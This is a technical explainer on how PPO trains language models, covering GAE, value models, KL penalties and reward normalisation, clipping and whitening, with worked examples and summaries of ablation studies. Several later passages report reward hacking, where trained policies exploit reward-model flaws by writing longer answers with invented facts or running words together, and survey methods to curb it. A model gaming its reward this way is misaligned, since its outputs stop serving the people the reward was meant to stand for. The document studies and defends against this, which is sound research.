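# Which parts of PPO matter when training language models: advantage estimation, value models and reward normalisation

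## How PPO trains a language model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which means it lets a model act, scores the outcome, and makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2017, when reinforcement learning was mostly used for games and simulated robots. It later became the standard way to train language models on human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of reasoning models still use modified forms of PPO, often training on mathematics problems and checking answers automatically instead of using human opinion.

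A typical PPO implementation rescales the rewards, trains a second network to predict them, uses those predictions to compute a score for every token, rescales the scores, and limits how much one update can change the model. Engineers can change or remove most of these parts without altering the rest. Researchers have done so many times, but they disagree about which parts matter when training language models.

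### Text generation as a series of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model, with weights $\theta$, which gives each possible next token a probability. The state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, which is the old text with the token added.

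The reward comes late. In the usual setup a response earns one score, $R$, after its last token. The return from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the response at token $T$, with a discount $\gamma$ that can make later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training normally uses $\gamma = 1$ because the goal is to improve the whole response rather than individual tokens. With no discount and a single final reward, every token in a response has the same return.

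A score of 1 for a 300-token answer doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. The simplest policy-gradient method raises the log-probability of every token in proportion to the return. This update points in the right direction on average, but it is very noisy, because two responses that begin identically can get quite different scores. Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces the noise and leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen. PPO uses a learned baseline, the value $V(s_t)$, which predicts the return from the unfinished response. The return minus the value estimates the advantage, which is how much better the chosen token is than the policy's average choice at that point.

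### The four models

Training on preferences takes four models. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the common arrangement, which starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples (supervised fine-tuning).

| Model | Job | Starting point | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | The fine-tuned model | Yes |
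| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities from which the policy's drift is measured | The fine-tuned model | No |
| Reward model | Gives each finished response one score | A language model trained on human comparisons | No |
| Value model, or critic | Predicts the return from each unfinished response | The reward model | Yes |

The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. Its training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and before PPO begins, practitioners often shift the scores so that the fine-tuned model's responses average zero.

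Four models take a lot of memory. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert puts the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, so all four need about 56 gigabytes before any gradients or optimiser state. Santacroce and colleagues put PPO's total memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. The value model is an obvious candidate for removal because it is a full-sized network that needs its own training and has no use once PPO ends.

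### One training iteration

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts, typically a few hundred. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the program stores the probability the policy assigned to each token it sampled. We call the policy at this point $\pi_{\text{old}}$ because its weights are about to change.

The reward model then scores each finished response, while the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. The gap between the two sets of log-probabilities gives the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the standard preference setup the penalty enters the reward itself, token by token:

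$$r_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] \;+\; \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a common range. In PPO, the model therefore receives a small positive or negative reward at every token and one large reward at the end.

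Next come the values. The value model predicts the return at every position, and the program computes the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the reward at a token plus the change in predicted value across it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next value there is zero. If the value model were exact, the TD error would simply be the advantage, since in text the next state follows with certainty from the chosen token. No value model is exact, however. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) hedges against its errors by adding in the TD errors of later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per token:

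$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the token's own TD error remains, so the estimate depends heavily on the value model's next prediction. (Using predictions in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping.) This estimate has little noise but includes any systematic error in the predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum reduces to $G_t - V(s_t)$, the observed return minus the baseline. This removes the bias from later predictions but adds all the randomness in the rest of the response.

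### A four-token example

In this example, a four-token response receives a final reward of 1, with no KL penalty or discount. The value model predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 before the four tokens, respectively.

| Token | Predicted value before it | TD error | Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
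| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The quickest way to fill in the last two columns is to work backwards from the final token, because each advantage is the token's own TD error plus $\lambda$ times the next token's advantage. For the third token at $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage is 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.59.

The predicted value fell from 0.6 to 0.4 across the second token, so its TD error is negative, and with $\lambda = 0$ PPO would make that token less likely. With $\lambda = 1$ its advantage is 0.4, because the response eventually succeeded, and PPO would make it more likely. If the value model was right, the second token was a mistake that the third corrected, so $\lambda = 1$ reinforces a mistake. But the value model may have been wrong, in which case $\lambda = 0$ discourages a good token. A single response isn't enough to tell which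 is the case.

GAE is also a weighted average of advantage estimates made over different numbers of tokens. For the first token, the estimate is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 looking one token ahead, 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 looking two ahead, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 looking three ahead, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 using the whole response. At $\lambda = 0.95$, these estimates get weights of about 0.05, 0.0475, 0.045 and 0.857, so their weighted average is about 0.44. In a response this short, $\lambda = 0.95$ is therefore close to using the final outcome alone.

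### Updating the policy and the value model

Many implementations now whiten the advantages across the batch: they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Then the weights change. PPO compares the probability of each sampled token under the current policy with its stored probability,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and minimises the clipped policy loss:

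$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function keeps its first argument between the two limits, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.1 or 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, its advantage is positive, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The loss falls as the probability rises to 0.12 and is flat above that, so the token then contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero once the probability has fallen to 0.08. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way, such as one with a positive advantage whose probability has dropped, still gets its full gradient. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates driven by other tokens can still carry a probability well past 0.12.

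On the first gradient step, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so clipping has no effect. Clipping matters on later steps because PPO splits each batch into minibatches and often passes over the batch several times (Lambert gives two to six as typical), so the policy drifts from the one that generated the responses.

The value model trains alongside, on a squared error:

$$L_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2\Big]$$

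Here $\phi$ stands for the value model's weights and $\hat{G}_t$ for the target. The target can be the observed return or, as in Lambert's code, the advantage estimate plus the value predicted at sampling time. In the four-token example, the second method gives a target of 1 at every position when $\lambda = 1$, and about 0.94, 0.96, 0.99 and 1 when $\lambda = 0.95$. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects the value model too, unless an implementation computes the target separately from the advantages. After the passes over the batch, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and training continues with the next batch of prompts.

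Lambert lists several implementation bugs that let training run but make the model learn the wrong thing. The reward may be attached to the last padding position instead of the last real token, prompt tokens may be counted in the policy loss, or stored probabilities may be mistaken for current ones, so the ratio is always 1.

### Why implementation details became a research question

Researchers suspected that PPO's success came more from its code than from its equations before they used it to train language models. PPO began as a refinement of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which caps the KL divergence between successive policies using a computationally intensive second-order calculation. PPO's clipping was meant to limit policy changes with less computation, and most people credited clipping with PPO's better results.

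Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, went through the standard PPO code and found nine additions that the original paper barely mentioned or left out. They included dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, clipping rewards, a second clip on the value loss, a special initialisation of the network weights and a decaying learning rate. On simulated walking robots, the team ran PPO with every on-off combination of four of these and tuned the learning rate each time. Reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay each made a marked difference; clipping the value loss was not on their list of additions that did. They then crossed the algorithm with the additions, training at least 80 agents for each estimate of average reward:

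| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with the additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Plain PPO is hardly better than plain TRPO, and the additions help both. PPO with the additions but without clipping beats plain PPO on all three tasks. Engstrom and colleagues also measured the probability ratios during training on the Humanoid task and found that the largest ones consistently exceeded the limit that clipping is meant to impose. They make the stronger claim that the core algorithm hardly matters once the additions are fixed. This fits the Hopper results better than the Humanoid results, where TRPO with the additions leads PPO by more than 200 points. Some of that lead may come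 from tuning, because the team searched over the additions for TRPO and for the clip-free variant but used the standard set for PPO.

Within weeks, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) followed with a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, in which they implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They worried that varying one choice while fixing the others can mislead, because choices interact, as learning rate and minibatch size do. This concern applies equally to language models. Randomising all 50 at once made nearly every run fail, so they randomly varied groups of related choices around a configuration known to work. They judged each setting by the 95th percentile of the runs that used it, which approximates what a practitioner would get after tuning everything else in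 the group.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that GAE with $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well on all five tasks. Whitening the advantages within each minibatch made little difference, and clipping the value loss hurt at every threshold they tried. Normalising the value function's targets was crucial on two tasks but did significant harm on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had seen a form of it help. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they had switched off value clipping in that experiment. The two studies also differ somewhat on the policy loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that PPO's clipped loss beat the alternatives on four of the five tasks, and that the plain policy gradient, which has no protection against drift during repeated passes, was among the worst.

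It is unclear how much of this should carry over to language models. Engstrom and colleagues' agents were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained from random weights. A language model has billions of weights and is already very capable when PPO starts, and the aim is to change it without losing those capabilities. Some of the most important choices in the robot studies, such as normalising sensor readings or narrowing the initial spread of movements, have no direct equivalent in text.

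### The first broad study on language models

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), from Fudan University and ByteDance, tested the accumulated tricks one after another on a chat model in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model that they had fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. The preference rewards came from a model trained on comparisons labelled by hired annotators. The prompt set contained 20,000 prompts that called for helpful answers and 8,000 that tested for harmless ones. Each iteration sampled 128 responses and updated on minibatches of 32, with $\lambda = 0.9$ except in the experiments that varied $\lambda$. To save computation, most of the experiments used a random subset of the data and stopped once the curves had diverged enough to compare.

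They first found that with ordinary PPO, the reward climbed and the training losses converged smoothly, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the higher-scoring responses better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly. This was unsurprising because, in the test pairs where its scores differed most from the annotators' preferences, the Chinese reward model had given higher scores to longer answers containing invented facts. As the policy moves towards such text, its responses become less like those in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the scores become a poor measure of quality.

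So Zheng and colleagues tracked three other quantities: the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, average response length, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token and falls when its responses become formulaic. Policies that had collapsed into a pattern wrote uniformly longer responses at lower perplexity. The group judged the tricks largely by whether they kept these three measures steady, and concluded that constraining the policy was the key to stable training.

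Zheng and colleagues report that they could use these measures to spot serious deviations but found it hard to rank two models of similar ability. They also say they aimed for stability rather than the best final performance. When their curves for two variants coincide, neither variant collapsed sooner, but one could still have produced better answers.

### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

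Most later work on PPO's components uses verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. The reward is usually 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if not. This removes the reward model, which is one of the four models and the usual starting point for the value model. An automatic check is harder to fool than a learned score, and researchers can measure success directly as the share of unseen problems solved. This makes the problem Zheng and colleagues had with rising but meaningless rewards much less severe.

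Lambert notes that rewards of 0 or 1 make the return noisier than closely clustered scores do, and that many developers who moved from preferences to verifiable rewards switched off the KL penalty. Responses also get longer. A chat answer may run to a few hundred tokens, while a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, often takes thousands. In the four-token example, the final token's TD error had a weight of 0.86 in the first token's advantage estimate at $\lambda = 0.95$. Over a hundred tokens that weight falls to 0.006, and over a thousand it is practically zero.

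An ablation in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other. If a component is harmless in chat training but ruins training in mathematics, the cause may be the kind of reward, the missing KL penalty or the length of the response. These three tend to change together, so comparing the two settings will not show which one is responsible.

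## Scaling, normalising and clipping the reward

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero, and their spread varies between reward models, so PPO implementations usually transform the scores before computing advantages. Four operations are common, and they act at different points in the training loop. In the table, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent scores or, in the bottom row, of all the token rewards in a minibatch.

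| Operation | Formula | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Centring and scaling the reward model | $R' = gR + b$, with fixed $g$ and $b$ | Once, before PPO begins |
| Dividing by a running standard deviation | $R' = R/\sigma$ | On each new batch of scores |
| Normalising and clipping | $R' = \text{clip}\big((R-\mu)/\sigma,\,-\delta,\,\delta\big)$ | On each new batch of scores, before the KL penalty |
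| Whitening per-token rewards | $r'_t = (r_t-\mu)/\sigma + \mu$ | After the program has combined the score with the KL penalty |

OpenAI's 2019 code for training language models on preferences centred the reward model's scores and whitened the per-token rewards, as Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) documents. The code sampled responses from the pretrained model and measured the mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$ of their scores. It then changed each score $r$ to $gr + b$, where $g = 1/\sigma_D$ and $b = -\mu_D/\sigma_D$. If the scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 4, then $g$ is 0.25, $b$ is −0.75, and a score of 7 becomes 1.

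In its later work on summarising Reddit posts, OpenAI did not rescale the reward but shifted it by a constant, so that human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did the same in their open reproduction of that work, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

Dividing the reward by a constant and adding a KL penalty afterwards is the same as leaving the reward alone and strengthening the penalty:

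$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R}{\sigma}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

The factor $1/\sigma$ in front of the bracket does not change which policy maximises the objective, so the best policy is the one for the original reward with coefficient $\beta\sigma$. If $\sigma = 4$, switching on reward scaling while leaving $\beta$ at 0.05 raises that coefficient to 0.2, which quadruples the penalty relative to the reward.

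The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.05$, one extra point of score multiplies a response's probability relative to other responses by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. At $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. Training never gets near the optimum for $\beta = 0.05$, but $\beta$ still determines how strongly training favours high scores.

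An ablation that turns scaling on and off at a fixed $\beta$ therefore also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The relative strength can also differ between reward models at the same $\beta$. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 throughout, but the scores of their reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 on validation data. Relative to the spread of the scores, the penalty was about 40% stronger for the 2.8-billion-parameter model than for the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

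With a running standard deviation, the effective coefficient changes during training. If the scores bunch together and $\sigma$ falls from 4 to 2, the effective coefficient falls from 0.2 to 0.1 with $\beta$ unchanged. The coefficient can also rise. Zheng and colleagues found that the distribution of scores grew a long tail once their policy had collapsed, which would raise $\sigma$ and strengthen the penalty.

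Without a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by a constant has little effect on the policy. It scales every advantage by the same factor, which advantage whitening then removes. Without whitening, most of the factor still cancels because Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent size.

### Adding a constant to the reward

Adding a constant $c$ to the final score raises the return from every token by $c$. Once the value model has learned to predict the higher returns, the advantages are the same as before. Until then, its error appears in the TD error of the last token, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ only 8% of that reaches the advantage of a token 50 places earlier. Early in training, a badly centred reward therefore mainly raises or lowers the probabilities of tokens near the ends of responses, which is one practical reason to centre it.

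Adding a constant to every token's reward, however, gives the policy an incentive to change the length of its responses. If the constant is −0.02, a 300-token response loses 6 points and a 200-token response loses 4, so the policy can gain 2 points by writing 100 fewer tokens. No baseline removes this incentive. Suppose the policy would write 50 more tokens on average from some point. An accurate value model includes the expected penalty of 1.00 in its prediction there. If the policy instead ends the response with its next token, the penalty is only 0.02, which raises that token's advantage by 0.98.

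Whitening per-token rewards adds exactly this kind of constant. The formula in the table rearranges to

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

and the second term is the same for every token, whatever the token did. Take a minibatch of 50-token responses that each score 2 and pay a KL penalty of 0.01 per token. The mean token reward is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Whitening turns the score of 2 into about 7.1 and charges each token 0.077. Twenty more tokens would cost about 1.5, which is equivalent to 0.43 points of the original score.

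The penalty becomes a bonus when the mean reward is negative, as it can be early in training. This assumes that $\sigma$ is below 1, which it normally is, because one token in each response carries the whole score and the other tokens' rewards are close to zero. The constant did no harm in OpenAI's 2019 code because the program sampled responses of a fixed length, 24 tokens in the tasks that Hugging Face reproduced. Most later programs let the policy end the response, so lengths vary.

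### What the value model can absorb

One can argue that reward normalisation and reward whitening are both unnecessary, because each replaces a reward $r$ with $wr + b$ for some numbers $w$ and $b$. The return then becomes $wG_t + b'_t$, where $b'_t$ collects the constants from token $t$ to the end. If the value model learns to predict $wV(s_t) + b'_t$, subtracting its prediction from the return leaves an advantage of $wA_t$. Advantage whitening removes the $w$ from the policy loss, and adjusting the weight on the value loss compensates for the change in scale there. If the reward is normalised before the KL penalty is applied, $\beta$ must also be multiplied by $w$. GAE is linear in the rewards and predicted values, so the argument also holds when $\lambda \neq 1$.

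The argument holds for adding a constant to the final score and for multiplying the reward by a fixed scale. It fails for adding a constant to every token's reward, because $b'_t$ then depends on how many tokens remain, and the value model can only predict the average of that number. The difference between the actual number and the average stays in the advantage, which creates an incentive to write shorter or longer responses.

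Another weakness of the argument is that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ vary from batch to batch, while the value model learned its predictions in the units of earlier batches. Large batches keep this error small but don't stop $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from drifting steadily. The argument also assumes that somebody retunes $\beta$, the value-loss weight and any setting in units of reward, such as the clipping range of the value loss or a fixed penalty for bad formatting.

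This argument does not apply to clipping, because two responses with normalised rewards of 1.2 and 4.0 both get 0.5 when $\delta = 0.5$, and no value model can recover the difference. In theory, then, clipping should change training in a way that centring and scaling cannot, and scaling should do little except alter the strength of the KL penalty.

### Scaling and clipping in chat training

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on preference rewards and first tried dividing each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards. The same scaling had made a marked difference in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots. The chat model's training followed the same course with or without scaling, and the model still collapsed into formulaic, high-scoring responses.

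They then normalised the rewards and clipped them at $\pm\delta$. This kept training steadier than ordinary PPO, although earlier work had found reward clipping useless or harmful in some settings. With a limit as tight as $\delta = 0.3$, about 76% of responses get a reward of exactly 0.3 or −0.3 if the scores are normally distributed, so the reward shows little more than whether a response was above or below average. A good response can get the same reward as one that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

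With larger thresholds, the policy moved further from its starting point and reached higher rewards in the second half of training. As with ordinary PPO, higher rewards did not necessarily mean better responses, which made it hard to choose $\delta$ from a few trials. Even at 0.3, where training looked stable for a while, their measures of drift kept rising, and they expected a longer run to collapse in the same way. They recommend a fairly loose limit combined with another constraint on the policy.

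The drift probably continues because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change as the policy changes. Once the average score has risen from 2 to 6, a response must score above 6 to get a positive reward. The limit restricts the reward a response can get in one batch, but not how far scores can rise over many batches.

PPO-max, the recipe that Zheng and colleagues settled on, normalises and clips rewards using the mean and variance of past scores, then adds the KL penalty. Because the penalty is added after clipping, it is not capped and can outgrow the clipped reward if the policy drifts far enough. PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. When annotators compared the English PPO-max model with its fine-tuned starting point, they preferred PPO-max on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the starting point on 5%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. PPO-max also pretrains the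 value model and adds a language-modelling loss, among other changes, so these results do not isolate the effect of reward clipping.

Zheng and colleagues found that clipping the advantages had similar effects to clipping the rewards but was harder to tune, and they preferred to clip the rewards. They also advised against combining several such operations, because some of them conflict.

### Reward whitening and missing end tokens in summarisation

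Huang and colleagues tested per-token reward whitening. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, with preference rewards, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. Each run used a million sampled summaries, and GPT-3.5 judged the trained models' summaries against human-written ones.

Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. But GPT-3.5 generally chose a PPO model's summaries more often when they were longer. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. The per-token penalty worked out above may explain the shorter summaries. A trained summariser gets mostly positive scores, and when the mean reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, whitening penalises every token.

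The same program gives a score of −1 to any summary that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token, the special token that marks where a response stops. Such a summary has no valid score because the reward model is trained only on its score at that token. The model's outputs at other positions are meaningless and nearly always negative. In one summary that Huang and colleagues print, the output is 0.65 at the end-of-text token and between −7 and −1.8 at most other positions. OpenAI's 2019 code also gave −1 to responses without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

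A fixed score of −1 makes the zero point and the scale of the reward model matter, even if the value model is perfect. The 2019 code normalised the scores to mean 0 and variance 1, so −1 was one standard deviation below the pretrained model's average. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, but did not rescale them. Their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to one summary by a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model. If PPO had trained on that reward model, leaving out the end token and scoring −1 would have given a higher reward than finishing that summary. The trained models did learn to end their summaries. Huang and colleagues attribute this to using separate tokens for padding and for the end of the text, which meant that fine-tuning had already taught the model to stop.

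Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised the reward despite centring and a KL penalty of 0.05. They reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and earned higher total rewards than the others even with the penalty subtracted, but GPT-3.5 picked their summaries over the human ones less than 20% of the time. These policies had started to run words together without spaces.

### Bounded rewards and reward hacking

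Those runs are cases of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. More recent work has tried to prevent it by flattening the reward at the top, where the reward model is least reliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). They subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt and pass the difference through the sigmoid function:

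$$R' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R - R_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The standard training loss for reward models uses the same function to turn a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. So $R'$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new response beats the reference. It starts near 0.5, because the policy's first responses are much like the reference ones. Moving from level with the reference to one point ahead raises the reward by 0.23, but moving from 5 points ahead to 10 raises it by less than 0.01, so the policy gains almost nothing from extreme scores.

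To compare ways of transforming the reward, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, with PPO for one pass over a public preference dataset. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts with those of the fine-tuned model it had started from, correcting for length. DeepSeek-V3 also scored the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions.

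| Reward | Formula | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | – | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unchanged | $R$ | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Normalised | $(R-\mu)/\sigma$ | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped | $\text{clip}(R,\,\mu-\sigma,\,\mu+\sigma)$ | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | log of the sigmoid of $R - R_{85}$ | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Min-max | $(R-R_{\min})/(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$ | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
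| PAR | sigmoid of $R - R_{\text{ref}}$ | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Here $\mu$, $\sigma$, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are running statistics, and $R_{85}$ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference responses' scores. Normalising did no better than leaving the reward alone, which agrees with the theory and with Zheng and colleagues' result for scaling. Clipping did not help either, possibly because its limits rose with the policy's scores.

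The min-max result is harder to explain by the shape of the reward. At any one moment, min-max is a shift and a division, like normalisation, but it divides by the whole range of scores, which is usually several times their standard deviation. By the equivalence above, this amounts to a much stronger KL penalty. Fu and colleagues' other tests are consistent with this. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward and improved the win rate, and so did lowering the ceiling on the reward. Some of PAR's lead over the unchanged reward probably also comes from a stronger effective penalty. Isolating the benefit of the curve would require tuning $\beta$ separately for each transformation.

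The table also shows how well each method performs after a full pass over the data, not the best model it can produce. With the unchanged reward, the win rate fell during training, so stopping early would have given a better model than the one that won 0.1% of comparisons. Fu and colleagues regard PAR's wider window for stopping as one of its main benefits. Its reward curve levels off around when the win rate is high, and practitioners can see that curve without running extra evaluations. PAR also remained effective over two passes and needed only one reference response per prompt.

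Fu and colleagues compared several S-shaped curves with and without first subtracting the reference score, and the centred versions consistently won more often. Without a curve, a value model could absorb the subtracted constant on its own, but with one, the constant determines whether the policy starts on the steep part or the flat part. They also tried a steep sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, but the policy learned slowly at first and still hacked the reward later.

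Fu and colleagues think that bounding the reward helps mainly by making the value model easier to train, since very large rewards produce large squared errors and unstable advantages. They prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when every reward has an absolute value below 1. This bound is infinite in the usual case of $\gamma = 1$, but a score between 0 and 1 still has a variance of at most 0.25.

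Comparing algorithms gives better evidence for their explanation. On a second preference dataset, PAR helped under PPO and another method that uses a value model. It made less difference under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt and has no value model. However, GRPO also normally divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which already makes the size of the rewards matter less. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this division can do harm with preference rewards by magnifying noise.

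A bounded reward limits how far the best policy can drift from the starting policy, but the limit depends on $\beta$. With PAR, the starting policy's reward is about 0.5 and the maximum is 1, so the best policy's KL penalty is at most about 0.5. That allows a KL divergence of 5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 50 at $\beta = 0.01$, as much as in one of Huang and colleagues' collapsed runs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that reshaping the reward fails under very aggressive optimisation unless something also restrains the policy's drift.

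Any fixed curve treats all high scores alike, including deserved ones. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the scores unchanged and try to judge the reliability of each response separately. They ask how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign. The answer is

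$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $A_j$ is the response's score minus its group's average, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the response, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. A small advantage on a response unlike the rest of its group is easy to overturn. They multiply each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. If two responses both have an advantage of 0.5 but lie at distances 2 and 10 from the group average, their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.25 and 0.05. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the weights are 0.6 and −1, so the update for the second response is reversed.

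Ono and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries and general instructions, using a separate reward model in place of human judges. Their method had the highest win rate in most settings. They compared it with reward-model ensembles and other ways of handling uncertainty, so it is unclear whether it beats a simple bounded reward. They also built it on a variant of GRPO and did not test it with standard PPO in the main comparisons.

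### Rewards with several parts

When a reward adds up several terms, the scale of each term also sets its weight. *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka et al., 2026) trains small models to draw floor plans, using a reward that combines a preference score, learned from architects' rankings, with automatic checks of geometry and function. The checks give values between 0 and 1, but the preference score is unbounded and could outweigh them, so the paper replaces it with $\tanh(R/\alpha)$, which stays between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 5$, a score of 5 becomes 0.76 and a score of 10 becomes 0.96.

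Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues train with GRPO, which has no value model to stabilise, so their motive is to balance the reward terms. Unlike PAR, their formula does not subtract a reference score, so where the first floor plans fall on the curve depends partly on the reward model's arbitrary zero. They point out that $\alpha$ also changes how strongly the architects' preferences influence the policy, so they tested several values.

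Verifiable rewards can be just as sensitive. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), reinforcement learning trains a model to write reusable solvers, and one term of the reward depends on an estimate of the largest total that a solution could achieve. When the experimenters switched to another reasonable estimate, keeping the prompt, reward weights and training budget the same, the average pass rate over three random seeds fell from 97.8% to 70.4%. Two of the seeds ended at 57.5% and 55.2%, but the third reached 98.5%, so a single run could have made the change look harmless.

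## Initialising and pretraining the value model

The value model can compensate for a change in the reward's scale only after it has learned to predict the returns, which it hasn't done when PPO starts. Engineers have to choose its initial weights and decide whether to train it before updating the policy.

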